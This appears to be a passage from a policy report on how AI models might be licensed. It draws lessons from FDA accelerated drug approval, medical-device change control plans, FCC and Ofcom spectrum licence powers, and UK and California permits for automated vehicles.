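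Early approval still helped many people. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs under accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020, and that these patients gained roughly 76,000 years of life in total. Three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain. Meanwhile, 17% of the patients took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn, and the early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. These figures are modelled, but they suggest that a regulator could tighten the scheme considerably and keep most of the benefit if it could tell in advance which few drugs would succeed, which it usually can't.

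### Makena

Makena was an injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in 2011 because, in a trial of 463 women, fewer of those who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. Nobody had shown that their babies were healthier. The US health department's inspector general later examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including Makena. According to Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program*, the FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers or outside advisers.

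The confirmatory trial, known as Trial 003, had started recruiting in 2009, before the approval. But once American doctors could prescribe Makena, their patients had little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. The company recruited about three quarters of the 1,700 participants in other countries, and the trial did not finish until 2018. About 11% of women gave birth before 35 weeks in both the Makena and placebo groups, and babies in the two groups had serious complications at similar rates.

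In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena's approval. Covis, which came to own the drug, fought the proposal, arguing that the women in the trial had faced a lower risk than the American women who most needed it. Some doctors also wanted to keep Makena, the only approved treatment for its purpose. At the hearing two years later, the advisory committee voted 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market. The FDA withdrew the approval on 6 April 2023, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), 30 months after the proposal. By then the drug had been on sale for twelve years.

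Covis's argument had some merit. A trial can miss a benefit if it recruits the wrong people, and the approval itself had pushed the trial towards the wrong people. But the uncertainty favoured the company, which could keep selling the drug during the dispute. A drug that earned $20 million a month would bring in $600 million during a dispute of that length, enough to cover large legal fees.

### What the 2022 reform changed

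Congress tightened the scheme in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it approves a drug. Companies must report on their progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the agency must publish information about those reports. The amended law also lets the FDA use a faster procedure to withdraw an approval if the company doesn't pursue its trial diligently, the trial fails, other evidence casts doubt on the drug, or the company promotes it misleadingly.

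The company still gets notice, an explanation, a meeting with the head of the FDA or a delegate, and a written appeal. Nobody who took part in the proposal can decide the appeal, except the head of the agency. The public can comment, and the company can ask for an advisory committee if none has considered the matter. The procedure no longer includes a full formal hearing like the one Makena's owner waited two years for.

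In 2025 draft guidance, the FDA said it generally intends to use its power to require that confirmatory trials be underway before accelerated approval, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025). A trial would count if it had begun enrolling, was making progress and had a realistic completion date. Drug companies told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that they mostly welcomed the change, because recruiting is easier before patients can get the drug outside the trial. Makena's trial would probably have met the basic requirement, since it was already enrolling when the drug was approved. A stricter rule would make approval depend on how much of the recruitment is complete, or delay approval until recruitment has finished.

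The first contested withdrawal under the new procedure went faster. The FDA withdrew Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, in February 2024, seven months after proposing to do so. A confirmatory trial had found more deaths among patients who took it. This was an easier case than Makena, because the harm was clear and the company had already stopped selling the drug in the United States. Avastin's withdrawal took only eleven months under the old rules, so this one case is weak evidence that the new procedure is much faster.

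The number of withdrawals has also risen. By Kaltenboeck and colleagues' count, the FDA ended six accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then, though the increase began before the reform. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026), a conference poster, found that manufacturers had requested 92% of withdrawals since 1992. The formal procedure probably matters most as a threat, because a company has less to gain by fighting if it expects to lose in seven months rather than thirty.

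The reform could not make the FDA use its powers consistently. Ocaliva, a drug for a rare liver disease, received accelerated approval in 2016. Its confirmatory trial failed, and in 2024 the FDA refused to grant full approval but let the drug stay on sale while it considered more data. The agency did not ask the company to withdraw Ocaliva until 2025, after further safety problems. IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA also refused full approval for Lumakras, a lung cancer drug, and then set a deadline of February 2028 for a new trial. European regulators have been patient with Lumakras. Its only specific obligation in Europe fell due in March 2023, and it was still on a conditional authorisation two years later.

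### Approving an AI device's future changes in advance

An approved drug stays the same, but developers of medical AI often want to retrain their software after the FDA has reviewed it. Requiring a new application for every change would slow improvements, including safety fixes, but allowing any change would make the original review almost meaningless. As a compromise, the FDA approves certain future changes together with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, Congress wrote it into law in FDORA, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in 2024.

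*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, explains that a plan has three parts. The developer describes the changes it expects to make, specifies how it will make and test each one, including the results the new version must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. If a change is in the plan and passes its tests, the developer can release it without asking again. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

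Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease without surgery, has already gone through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the developer had to retrain the model with each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, so that the model could not score well by recognising patients it had seen before. The new version then had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom it correctly clears). The developer also had to check that it did not perform unacceptably worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

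If a plan allows many updates, comparing each one only with the previous version can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a plan tolerates a drop of three percentage points for any group at each update. Sensitivity for women could fall from 85% to 82%, 79%, 76% and then 73% over four updates, and every update would pass. Improvements for men could keep overall sensitivity above its target throughout. The regulator can prevent this by also requiring a comparison with the original version.

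Few developers used these plans at first. According to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries by June 2026. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the devices authorised in 2024 and found plans documented for only a minority. However, 2024 is early to judge uptake, because the final guidance came out late that year. Some devices may also not need a plan, because their developers do not intend to retrain them.

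*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) raises a different criticism, about the doctors who use the devices. Doctors learn over time when to trust a system, but after an update the same scan may produce a different answer, and the doctor may be unable to find out why. A change can pass every test in the plan and still make that experience unreliable. Telling doctors about every small change would bury the important ones, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose disclosing changes that exceed set thresholds. They see a similar gap in the EU AI Act, which lets developers make changes foreseen in the original assessment without a new one.

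### Leverage before and after approval

A company waiting for approval cannot sell its product, so it has a strong reason to start the trial, accept an early deadline and supply whatever data the regulator wants. Approval removes much of that pressure, because the company now earns money while the evidence is late and the regulator has to build a case for withdrawing the product. Cliff writes that the FDA also "relinquishes significant leverage once it converts" an accelerated approval to a regular one.

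People also come to depend on the product. Elevidys, a $3.2 million gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in children, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. The FDA gave it full approval anyway and extended its use to children who could no longer walk. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded in 2025 that the company stop shipping it. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the FDA let shipments resume for children who could still walk. In January 2026, it formally removed approval for those who could not.

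However, a regulator's leverage before approval depends on its willingness to refuse. In 2016 the FDA considered Exondys 51, an earlier drug from the same company for the same disease. Patients with the disease lack a protein called dystrophin, and key FDA staff thought a drug would need to raise it to at least 10% of normal to be likely to help. In trials Exondys 51 achieved less than 1%. The agency approved it despite sharp internal disagreement and let the company supply confirmatory data later. The company has since missed the deadline for that data and still sells the drug.

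This suggests that an AI regulator could require the developer to have its monitoring working and its outside testers under contract before release, and could state in the licence what result would end the permission. An expiry date would also help, but only if renewal required the developer to produce the evidence it owed, because the European record shows that renewal easily becomes routine.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

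Drug approval depends on the product staying the same. Every dose of Makena had the same active ingredient as those in the trial, so a result from 2018 applied to a prescription written in 2020. A frontier developer may have replaced its model several times before a study of that length finishes. Change control plans partly solve the problem for Fibresolve, which does one job that researchers can check against confirmed diagnoses. Nobody can write an equivalent list of targets for everything a general-purpose model might do, and the changes that worry a regulator most are new abilities the developer did not foresee.

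The FDA also approves a drug for stated uses. Doctors can prescribe it for others, but the stated uses give the regulator specific claims to test and a specific approval to withdraw. Smakman and Davies stress that the same AI system can perform very differently in another setting, so good results in one hospital may be a poor guide to its performance in another, let alone in a bank. Their study of other industries also found that regulators often monitor products poorly after approval, even when those products have much narrower uses than AI.

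The confirmatory trial is the hardest part to copy for AI. Researchers can measure what people learn from an AI tutor by randomly assigning them to use it or go without. A trial like this cannot measure the chance that a model helps somebody attack a power grid, because such attacks are rare, attackers adapt, and the victims may never have used the model. The moral case for approving first and testing later is also weaker, because a patient with a fatal disease can reasonably accept an unproven drug, whereas people who depend on the power grid have no say in whether they bear the model's risks.

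Evidence about ordinary failures could arrive much sooner for AI than for drugs. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log errors and misuse as they happen and test a new version on thousands of cases in an afternoon. A regulator could therefore use the licence to require monthly reports and set the failure rate at which the developer must restrict the model, instead of waiting four years for a trial to finish.

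## Changing a licence after it is granted: radio spectrum

Frequent reports help a regulator only if it can act on them, which may mean changing the terms of a licence a company already holds. Radio regulators have had this power for decades. They need it because radio technology keeps changing. But they have to use it with some care, because companies spend billions of dollars on networks that are worthless without a licence.

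### What a spectrum licence specifies

Two transmitters using the same frequency in the same area can interfere with each other. To prevent this, section 301 of the US Communications Act of 1934 forbids people and companies to transmit without a licence. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the radio spectrum into bands, decides what each band is for and licenses companies to use it. The federal government's own transmitters are exempt. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, assigns their frequencies and presents other departments' views to the FCC.

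A spectrum licence typically specifies the frequencies, the maximum power, the area and how long the permission lasts. It also limits how much energy may spill into neighbouring frequencies, and it may require the holder to build a network by a certain date. In April 2026, for example, the FCC licensed AST SpaceMobile to connect ordinary phones directly to satellites. The grant covers 248 satellites and specifies the height and tilt of their orbits. According to Via Satellite's *FCC Grants AST SpaceMobile Commercial Authorization for Direct-to-Device Service* (2026), the company must launch 124 of them by 2 August 2030 and the rest by 2 August 2033. Deadlines like these discourage companies from holding unused frequencies that somebody else could use. The halfway deadline also gives the FCC three years' warning if the company falls behind.

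### How the FCC changes a licence

Under section 316 of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, the FCC may modify any station licence if it judges that the change will serve the public interest, even if the holder has done nothing wrong. The British gangmaster regulator can generally modify a licence only after a breach or with the holder's consent.

Before changing a licence, the FCC must tell the holder in writing what it proposes and why. The holder then has at least 30 days to protest, or less if life or property is at risk. Other licence holders may also protest if they think the change would modify their own licences. If the FCC holds a hearing, it generally has the burden of proof. Until 1983 a holder could ask for a public hearing before any change, but Congress replaced that with the simpler right to protest. A holder that loses can appeal to a federal court.

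The Supreme Court has read the word "modify" elsewhere in the Act to allow moderate changes but not fundamental ones. In the appeals court opinion *PSSI Global Services, L.L.C. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Katsas (2020) applied that reading to a very large change. Satellite companies could use the C-band, 500 megahertz (MHz) of spectrum, to send signals to the ground. In March 2020 the FCC gave 280 MHz of it to 5G mobile networks, left 20 MHz empty as a guard band to reduce interference, and kept only 200 MHz for satellites.

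The FCC made the change easier to accept by requiring the companies that won the 5G licences at auction to pay the satellite operators' moving costs, which it estimated at $3.3 billion to $5.2 billion. The winners also owed the operators a $9.7 billion bonus if the move was complete by December 2023, two years before the deadline. The FCC thought each year gained was worth about $15 billion to consumers, more than the entire bonus.

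Some small satellite operators, which were not eligible for any of this money, protested that section 316 did not allow the change. The FCC unanimously rejected their protest in August 2020, according to Via Satellite's *FCC Rejects Satellite Operators' C-Band Protest* (2020). They then lost in court. Katsas judged whether the 60% cut in spectrum was a fundamental change by asking if the operators could still provide essentially the same service. They had little or no American business, and the FCC had found that 200 MHz would meet their present and likely future needs. The court announced its judgment nine months after the FCC's order and almost two and a half years after the FCC first asked for comments, so even a broad power to vary licences can be slow to use when this much money is involved.

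The FCC can also revoke a licence. Most of the grounds in the Act, as summarised in *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States* (Taranto, 2026), involve misconduct, such as lying to the FCC or repeatedly breaking the licence's terms. But one covers newly discovered facts that would have justified refusing the original application. An AI regulator would want a similar ground for dangerous abilities discovered after release.

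### Ofcom's powers in Britain

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can vary or revoke a radio licence under Schedule 1 to the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 if the change is "objectively justifiable". It must give the holder its reasons and normally 30 days to respond. It then has a month to decide and a week to announce the decision. The formal steps therefore take less than ten weeks, not counting preparation or appeals.

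Ofcom can shorten the 30 days in an urgent case, such as a serious threat to public safety or serious operational problems for other radio users. If the holder has broken the licence's terms, Ofcom decides how long the holder has to respond. Ofcom can also vary a whole class of licences with one general notice. The schedule does not expressly rule out fundamental changes, although they would presumably be harder to justify.

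Unusually, Ofcom can also give up some of this power by promising in a licence to vary or revoke it only with the holder's consent, or only on listed grounds. Ofcom can therefore offer more certainty to a company about to build a national network than to one that needs a frequency for a few months. However, it can override any such promise for national security or to meet Britain's international obligations.

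### Why investors want certainty

A regulator's power to end a licence can deprive the public of a network even if the regulator never uses it, because a company will build only if it expects to keep the licence long enough to recover the cost. Suppose a network costs $1 billion and then earns $125 million a year for 15 years, or $1.875 billion in total. If there is a 5% chance each year after the first that the regulator ends the licence without compensation, the expected earnings fall to about $1.34 billion. At 10% they fall to about $993 million, which is less than the cost of building, so the company would do better not to build, even before counting interest.

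American licence holders can be compensated when their licences are changed, as in the C-band, but otherwise they have few formal guarantees. Section 301 of the Communications Act lets them use radio channels but not own them, and gives them no right beyond the terms of the licence. The Supreme Court added in 1940 that a licence was not meant to create anything like a property right.

The FCC often protects existing holders anyway. In April 2026 it dismissed petitions from SpaceX and Iridium, along with several companies' applications to use satellite bands. The FCC cited the difficulty of preventing interference and the risk to investment in its order, and said in its press release the requests affecting one pair of bands would have "upended this structure". Those are respectable reasons, but acting on them favours the companies that arrived first.

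### Ligado and GPS

Ligado, a satellite company, wanted to add a ground network on frequencies near those of GPS. GPS signals are very faint at ground level, so a strong transmitter on a nearby frequency can disrupt receivers. The FCC first authorised a ground network in 2004 and tightened the conditions a year later, after NTIA and others raised concerns about interference. It then spent years considering revised plans. In April 2020 it approved a network with much weaker transmitters by five votes to none, though two commissioners called it "an extremely close call".

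The main conditions below come from *FCC Grants Ligado MSS License Modification Applications* (2020), a summary by the law firm Telecommunications Law Professionals. The earlier power level comes from GPS World.

| Subject | What the licence required |
|---|---|
| Power | At most 9.8 decibel-watts per base station (just under 10 watts), down from 32 (about 1,600 watts) in earlier plans |
| Guard band | A gap of 23 MHz between the base stations' frequencies and the GPS band |
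| Notice | At least six months' warning to GPS manufacturers before switching on base stations |
| Repairs | Repair or replacement of US government GPS devices that the network disrupted or was likely to disrupt |
| Incident reports | A report to the FCC within one hour of learning of a GPS disruption |
| Emergency shutdown | A "stop buzzer" to switch off base stations around an affected area within 15 minutes of an FCC request |
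| Monitoring | Round-the-clock monitoring, quarterly reports and measurements taken by driving through each area |

Most of these conditions would be easy for an inspector to check, but other parts of the government thought them inadequate. In May 2020 NTIA, acting for the executive branch, asked the FCC to withdraw the approval or rewrite the conditions. In a separate request to suspend the order, NTIA called the FCC's measure of harmful interference "unproven" and its conditions "unworkable". It wanted further testing before Ligado operated anywhere.

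That June, the FCC chairman told senators that the Defense Department had had the draft decision for almost half a year, and that many people would think the conditions went further than the evidence required. The FCC refused to suspend its order.

The approval still had a serious weakness, because it required Ligado to coordinate with federal agencies that used GPS but, as Taranto notes, does not seem to have legally bound those agencies to cooperate. On 1 January 2021 Congress added conditions that made the company depend even more on the Defense Department. Ligado sued the government in October 2023, alleging that the department was using the company's frequencies and that officials would not cooperate. Ligado's bankruptcy case began in January 2025, according to *3rd Circ. Nixes Stay Of Bankruptcy Court Order In Ligado Case* (Cameron, 2026).

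Ligado had still not built the network by August 2026 (Neenan, 2026, *Aviation Groups, Iridium Still Don’t Like Ligado-AST Space Mobile Deal*). The following month it raised its damages claim from $39 billion to $50 billion (Neenan, 2026, *Ligado Now Claiming $50 Billion in Damages By Defense Department*).

The courts have not decided whether the government owes Ligado anything. The trial court held that Ligado had no property right against the FCC or Congress but might have one against other agencies. In March 2026 an appeals court set aside the part about other agencies and asked for a closer analysis. It asked, among other things, whether a right to transmit exists before the holder has met conditions that depend on others. Ligado told the court that it had by then met all the conditions requiring cooperation except one, which covers only the 1526–1536 MHz band.

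Nobody knows whether the agencies were right about GPS and prevented harm, or the FCC was right and their resistance deprived the country of a useful network, because the stop buzzer and the other safeguards have never operated on a working network. The case shows that a condition requiring another body's cooperation can give that body a veto. An AI licence that requires a security agency to test a model should therefore set a deadline for the test and state what happens if the agency misses it.

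### Dish and EchoStar

A change under section 316 can make a licence more valuable as well as less. Dish, a satellite television company, gained from a change to its satellite licences that the FCC proposed in March 2012, which allowed it to run a mobile network on the ground as well. The FCC thought it impractical for a separate operator to share the band, according to Justia's *NTCH, Inc. v. FCC* (2020). Another company, NTCH, argued that the FCC had exceeded its powers, but the D.C. Circuit (2020) disagreed.

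To get Dish to use its spectrum, the FCC set deadlines for how much of the country its network had to cover, some of them tied to the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint. The FCC later extended deadlines, but reopened the matter in 2025. Dish's parent company, EchoStar, then agreed to sell spectrum to other companies.

Coverage deadlines are hard to enforce strictly. A company that misses one has usually built part of the network, and taking away its licence could leave its customers without service and not connect anyone else sooner. An extension is often the sensible choice, but each one makes the next deadline less believable. Reopening an extension puts pressure back on the company but may disrupt plans it made around the later date.

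The sales came after the FCC reopened the matter, which suggests that the threat of losing licences can move spectrum to new owners without a formal revocation. EchoStar also had commercial reasons to sell, so this is not proof. The outcome was lenient as a penalty, because a company is paid for spectrum it sells but gets nothing for a licence it loses.

### Experimental licences

Radio regulators also issue experimental licences, which let a company test equipment briefly and within narrow limits. The regulator can end these much more easily than full licences. A company can also get permission to trial a planned service. According to Telecompetitor, AST SpaceMobile had FCC permission to test its phone service on one public-safety band about a year before it received its full licence.

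Even a small test can affect outsiders. PSSI, a company that broadcasts live events by satellite, lost the signal coming back from the satellite while covering an Iowa State football game. It blamed a nearby mobile phone tower operating in the C-band under an experimental licence. PSSI's outgoing broadcast continued, so the damage was slight. The FCC later adopted several protections for the full 5G service, including the guard band and filters for ground stations.

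An AI regulator could copy this by letting a developer offer a new model to a limited number of vetted customers for three months, under close monitoring. The developer would have to show the results before it could get a full licence. The regulator would keep the leverage that drug regulators lose at approval, because the developer could not yet sell the model widely and would have no right to continue after the three months.

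A trial of this kind would find common problems but miss rare ones. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a trial of 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. A regulator would need to add deliberate attempts to provoke rare failures and keep some of the trial's limits in the full licence.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Much of spectrum law exists because spectrum is scarce, a reason that has little bearing on AI. Two companies can release similar models without interfering with each other, so a regulator has no reason to make a developer release a model by a deadline. Nor would a rival be waiting to take over the developer's licence and compensate it, as 5G companies did for licence holders in the C-band. If an AI regulator wanted to compensate developers for a sudden change of terms, the money would probably have to come from taxpayers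 or a levy on the industry.

Interference is also much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. An inspector can check a 10-watt limit with an instrument, but no instrument can measure how much a model helps a criminal. The Ligado dispute suggests that measurement would not end the arguments, since the FCC and the executive branch still disagreed about how much interference was harmful after years of tests. AI licence conditions would be easier to enforce if they covered what people can check directly, such as who has access to a model, whether its monitoring is running and how quickly the developer can shut it off.

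A stop buzzer would be feasible for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but not for one whose weights the developer has published, since nobody can recall them. Switching off even a hosted model would not undo the harm already done, whereas a GPS receiver generally works again once the interfering transmitter stops transmitting.

In one respect, AI developers need less protection from licence changes than network builders do. A mobile network takes many years to pay for itself, but a developer may replace a frontier model within about a year and has to earn most of that model's income before then. The data centres last longer, but they can run other models. A 10% yearly risk of losing permission for one model would therefore discourage investment much less than the same risk to a 15-year spectrum licence, provided the developer could expect fair treatment for its next model.

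The American test for changing a licence would also work fairly well for AI. If a regulator made a developer block one dangerous use, most customers would still get essentially the same service, so the change would count as moderate. An order to withdraw the model would be closer to revocation, and the law should require stronger grounds for it.

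## Limits on where and how a system may operate: automated vehicles

A spectrum licence ties a transmitter to a place and a power level. Regulators similarly confine automated vehicles' driving software to particular roads, speeds, hours or weather. This software is harder to measure than a radio signal and its developers keep updating it, so regulating it is more like what an AI regulator would face than regulating drugs or spectrum is.

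### The self-driving test

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has the clearest statutory design, although its main scheme is not yet in use. Under section 1, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker intended a feature of it to let it travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is watching the vehicle or the road in order to step in immediately. The Act defines "safely" as to an "acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as with an "acceptably low risk" of breaking traffic law.

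The transport secretary must judge a car by the location and circumstances of the journeys it is meant for, so the same car might pass the test for dry motorways but fail it for snowy villages.

A separate document, the statement of safety principles, sets the standard for acceptable safety. Section 2 requires the transport secretary to frame it so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads become safer overall. That standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk or drowsy. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement before any vehicle can be authorised. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

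### What goes into an authorisation

An authorisation can cover one vehicle or a whole type, and it takes effect when it is entered in a public register. Section 4 requires the authorisation to identify each self-driving feature, explain how a person switches the feature on and off, and list the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes the test. It must also state whether the feature needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could take control but isn't driving. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test.

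Section 5 lets the transport secretary impose further duties by making regulations that apply generally or by attaching conditions to a single authorisation. Section 5(3) allows these conditions to cover anything that the regulations could cover.

Section 5(4) goes further by letting the transport secretary use conditions on individual authorisations to fulfil duties imposed by Parliament. For example, under section 7 the transport secretary must impose requirements designed to give the user-in-charge enough time to prepare when a car asks them to take over. Regulations could set the same number of seconds for every car. Alternatively, they could require companies to obey the conditions of their authorisations, one of which might allow ten seconds and another twenty. Either method fulfils the duty, but Parliament can reject only the regulations, not the individual conditions.

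### How the government defended this flexibility

The bill contained 35 powers to make rules later, and the government had to justify each one to a committee of the House of Lords. Its memorandum, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Bill*, defends individual conditions mainly on the grounds that vehicles differ so much. A motorway car must cope with overhead signs, which an airport shuttle may never encounter. A self-driving bus might need to recognise someone flagging it down. Conditions could also limit a service's hours or the number of vehicles in it. Operators of vehicles with no user-in-charge will need a separate licence, and here the department compared a firm moving dangerous goods with one delivering pizza.

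The department's other argument was the pacing problem. It thought detailed rules in the Act would quickly go out of date, while broader ones might fail to protect anyone or tell companies what to do. It mentioned automated valet parking, which had only recently become a realistic possibility and raised its own safety questions.

In its *3rd Report of Session 2023–24* (2023), the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee objected to powers that looked more like lawmaking, and did not single out the power to write individual conditions. One of the powers it objected to let ministers set the maximum fines for companies, by regulations that take effect unless Parliament objects. The department had cited two earlier laws as precedents, but the committee pointed out that both cap the fines in the Act itself, which the department's memorandum had not mentioned. Another power,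 to adapt older vehicle-approval rules, seemed to let ministers create criminal offences through the same kind of regulations.

The government made some concessions. According to the debate of 6 February 2024 reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), the minister accepted the committee's view on fines and proposed that Parliament should have to approve the regulations that set them. The bill also changed to require a vote in both Houses on the first statement of safety principles, which the original version would have let take effect unless Parliament objected.

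The committee's job is to examine transfers of legislative power, and a condition that binds one company looks more like administration. Treating such conditions as administration is reasonable while many companies hold authorisations on broadly similar terms. If only three or four companies hold them, as would probably be the case in frontier AI, their conditions could amount to most of the law for the industry, and Parliament would have no vote on any of it.

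### Changing or ending an authorisation

If the company agrees, the transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation at any time. Without agreement, section 8 requires one of three grounds: the company has failed to meet a requirement, the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction, or the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test in all the places and circumstances listed. Schedule 1 adds a further case and sets out the procedure, including appeals. If the transport secretary only suspects one of these three grounds, section 8 still permits a suspension or temporary variation during an investigation. A change takes effect as soon as the company is sent notice, unless the notice gives a later date.

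The last of the three grounds fills the gap in the gangmaster law. A car company might obey every condition and still discover that its software mistakes a certain kind of roadworks for open road. The transport secretary could then act, because the vehicle no longer passes the test. This power is narrower than the FCC's power over radio licences, but it may grow. If ministers raise the standard in the safety principles, some vehicles that used to pass will presumably fail, and the transport secretary could then change their authorisations.

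Section 9 allows a proportionate response. Varying an authorisation includes adding or removing conditions, so the transport secretary could stop permitting night driving and leave the rest of the authorisation unchanged. The revised authorisation must be one that the transport secretary could have granted as a new authorisation, so the secretary cannot keep an unsafe vehicle on the road by adding exceptions.

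Suspension also affects people who have broken no rule. A user-in-charge is not normally liable for how the car drives itself, but this protection depends on the authorisation. Somebody who unknowingly used a suspended feature could be legally responsible for a car they weren't driving. The Act therefore obliges the transport secretary to set requirements that reduce this risk. Businesses that build products on an AI model would need similar warning if a regulator suspended the model's licence.

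### What Britain has in force

These authorisation powers cannot operate until the safety principles take effect. *Automated Vehicles*, the government's consultation paper on the principles, places authorisation after technical approval of the vehicle and before monitoring and investigation once it is on the road. The consultation on the draft principles ran until September 2026, and the government expects the full scheme by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a minister's letter, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

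The government brought forward permits for automated passenger services, under Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, and they became available on 15 May 2026. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) shows that a Lords committee drew the permit regulations to the House's special attention only on 19 May, four days after they came into force.

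Until the full scheme begins, a company needs several permissions to run a driverless taxi pilot. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) describes them.

| Permission | Who gives it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle special order | Vehicle Certification Agency, for the transport secretary | Exempts the vehicle from rules it can't meet, on conditions written for that pilot |
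| Listing as self-driving | Transport secretary | Recognises that the vehicle can safely drive itself in at least some circumstances |
| Passenger permit | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, for the transport secretary | Replaces taxi, private hire or bus licensing |
| Local consent | Each taxi licensing or bus franchising authority concerned | Allows the passenger permit to cover that area |

A driverless car needs the special order because it is likely to break a 1986 regulation against leaving a motor vehicle unattended. To get the order, the company must submit a full safety case and show that the car drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Officials audit the company's processes, assess its evidence and run their own spot tests.

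The order's conditions follow the pattern of trigger, duty and deadline. A company must send an initial notice of a reportable event, such as a collision, within 24 hours of learning about it, and a fuller report within 30 days. For a cyberattack, the initial notice is due within 72 hours. The company must also tell the agency before making certain changes to hardware or software. Officials decide which changes require notice for each pilot, much as the FDA agrees a change control plan with the developer of a medical device. If the company breaks a condition, the agency can revoke the order.

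A passenger permit must specify the area, the vehicles, the period and any conditions. Its conditions must require the company to publish reports on how it protects passengers and meets the needs of older and disabled people. The legal maximum for a permit is five years, but permits for pilots will last about 12 to 18 months, according to the Department for Transport's *Government response* to its consultation. Most respondents supported the shorter initial period. Those who opposed the five-year maximum most often wanted permits of a year or less, because the technology changes fast.

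A company that applies for renewal between six and two months before its permit expires can keep operating until officials decide, but not beyond the five-year limit. Some taxi firms and local authorities noted that ordinary taxi licences have no such protection. The government accepted that a company might drag out its renewal in bad faith, but thought its powers to vary or withdraw the permit were enough to deal with this. *New scheme to fast track AV trials in 2026*, a summary of the proposals by the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that officials could vary a permit without the holder's consent.

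### London's first service

The first commercial service in London did not use the new scheme. In August 2026 Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licensed cars running software from the British company Wayve as ordinary private hire vehicles, according to Ingham (2026), in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*. The cars began carrying paying Uber passengers on 3 September. A licensed driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible for the car throughout. As of 4 September, no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London, according to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*.

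Starting with a driver may be sensible because it gives Wayve experience on London's streets with a human to correct mistakes. But these cars don't need a passenger permit, so the permit's compulsory public reports don't apply to them. A developer that dislikes the conditions of a new AI licence might similarly look for an older permission that covers its product.

*Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) blames the delay on infighting at Transport for London (TfL) and a power struggle at City Hall, as well as technical problems. By law, TfL has one chance to influence a driverless taxi permit, when it gives or refuses consent. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) calls for the whole permitting power to move from the government to TfL. In October, the committee noted that TfL had promised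 to publish guidance on how it would decide but had not given a date.

### California's two ladders

California has had permits for much longer, and it splits them between two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. A company usually works up through one agency's permits and then the other's.

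| Permit | Agency | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Trials with a trained person behind the wheel |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Trials with nobody behind the wheel |
| Deployment | DMV | Use by the public, within stated limits |
| Pilot | Utilities commission | Free rides, with or without a driver according to the permit |
| Deployment | Utilities commission | Paid rides, with or without a driver according to the permit |

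To get a DMV deployment permit, a manufacturer must describe the circumstances in which its vehicle can drive itself, including roads, speeds and weather. Engineers call these the vehicle's operational design domain. The manufacturer must also certify that the vehicle can't drive itself outside that domain. The description resembles the list of locations and circumstances in a British authorisation, but the company drafts it and the regulator accepts or refuses it. Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, once sued to keep secret some of the information it had given the DMV.

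### Cruise, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, gained permission to operate in San Francisco in stages. In June 2022 the state utilities commission let it charge for driverless rides, but only in part of the city, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. On 10 August 2023 the commissioners voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. City officials, who had no power to veto the decision, had objected, partly because stalled cars kept getting in the way of fire crews.

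One week later, a Cruise car with a passenger inside collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The following day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, and Cruise agreed.

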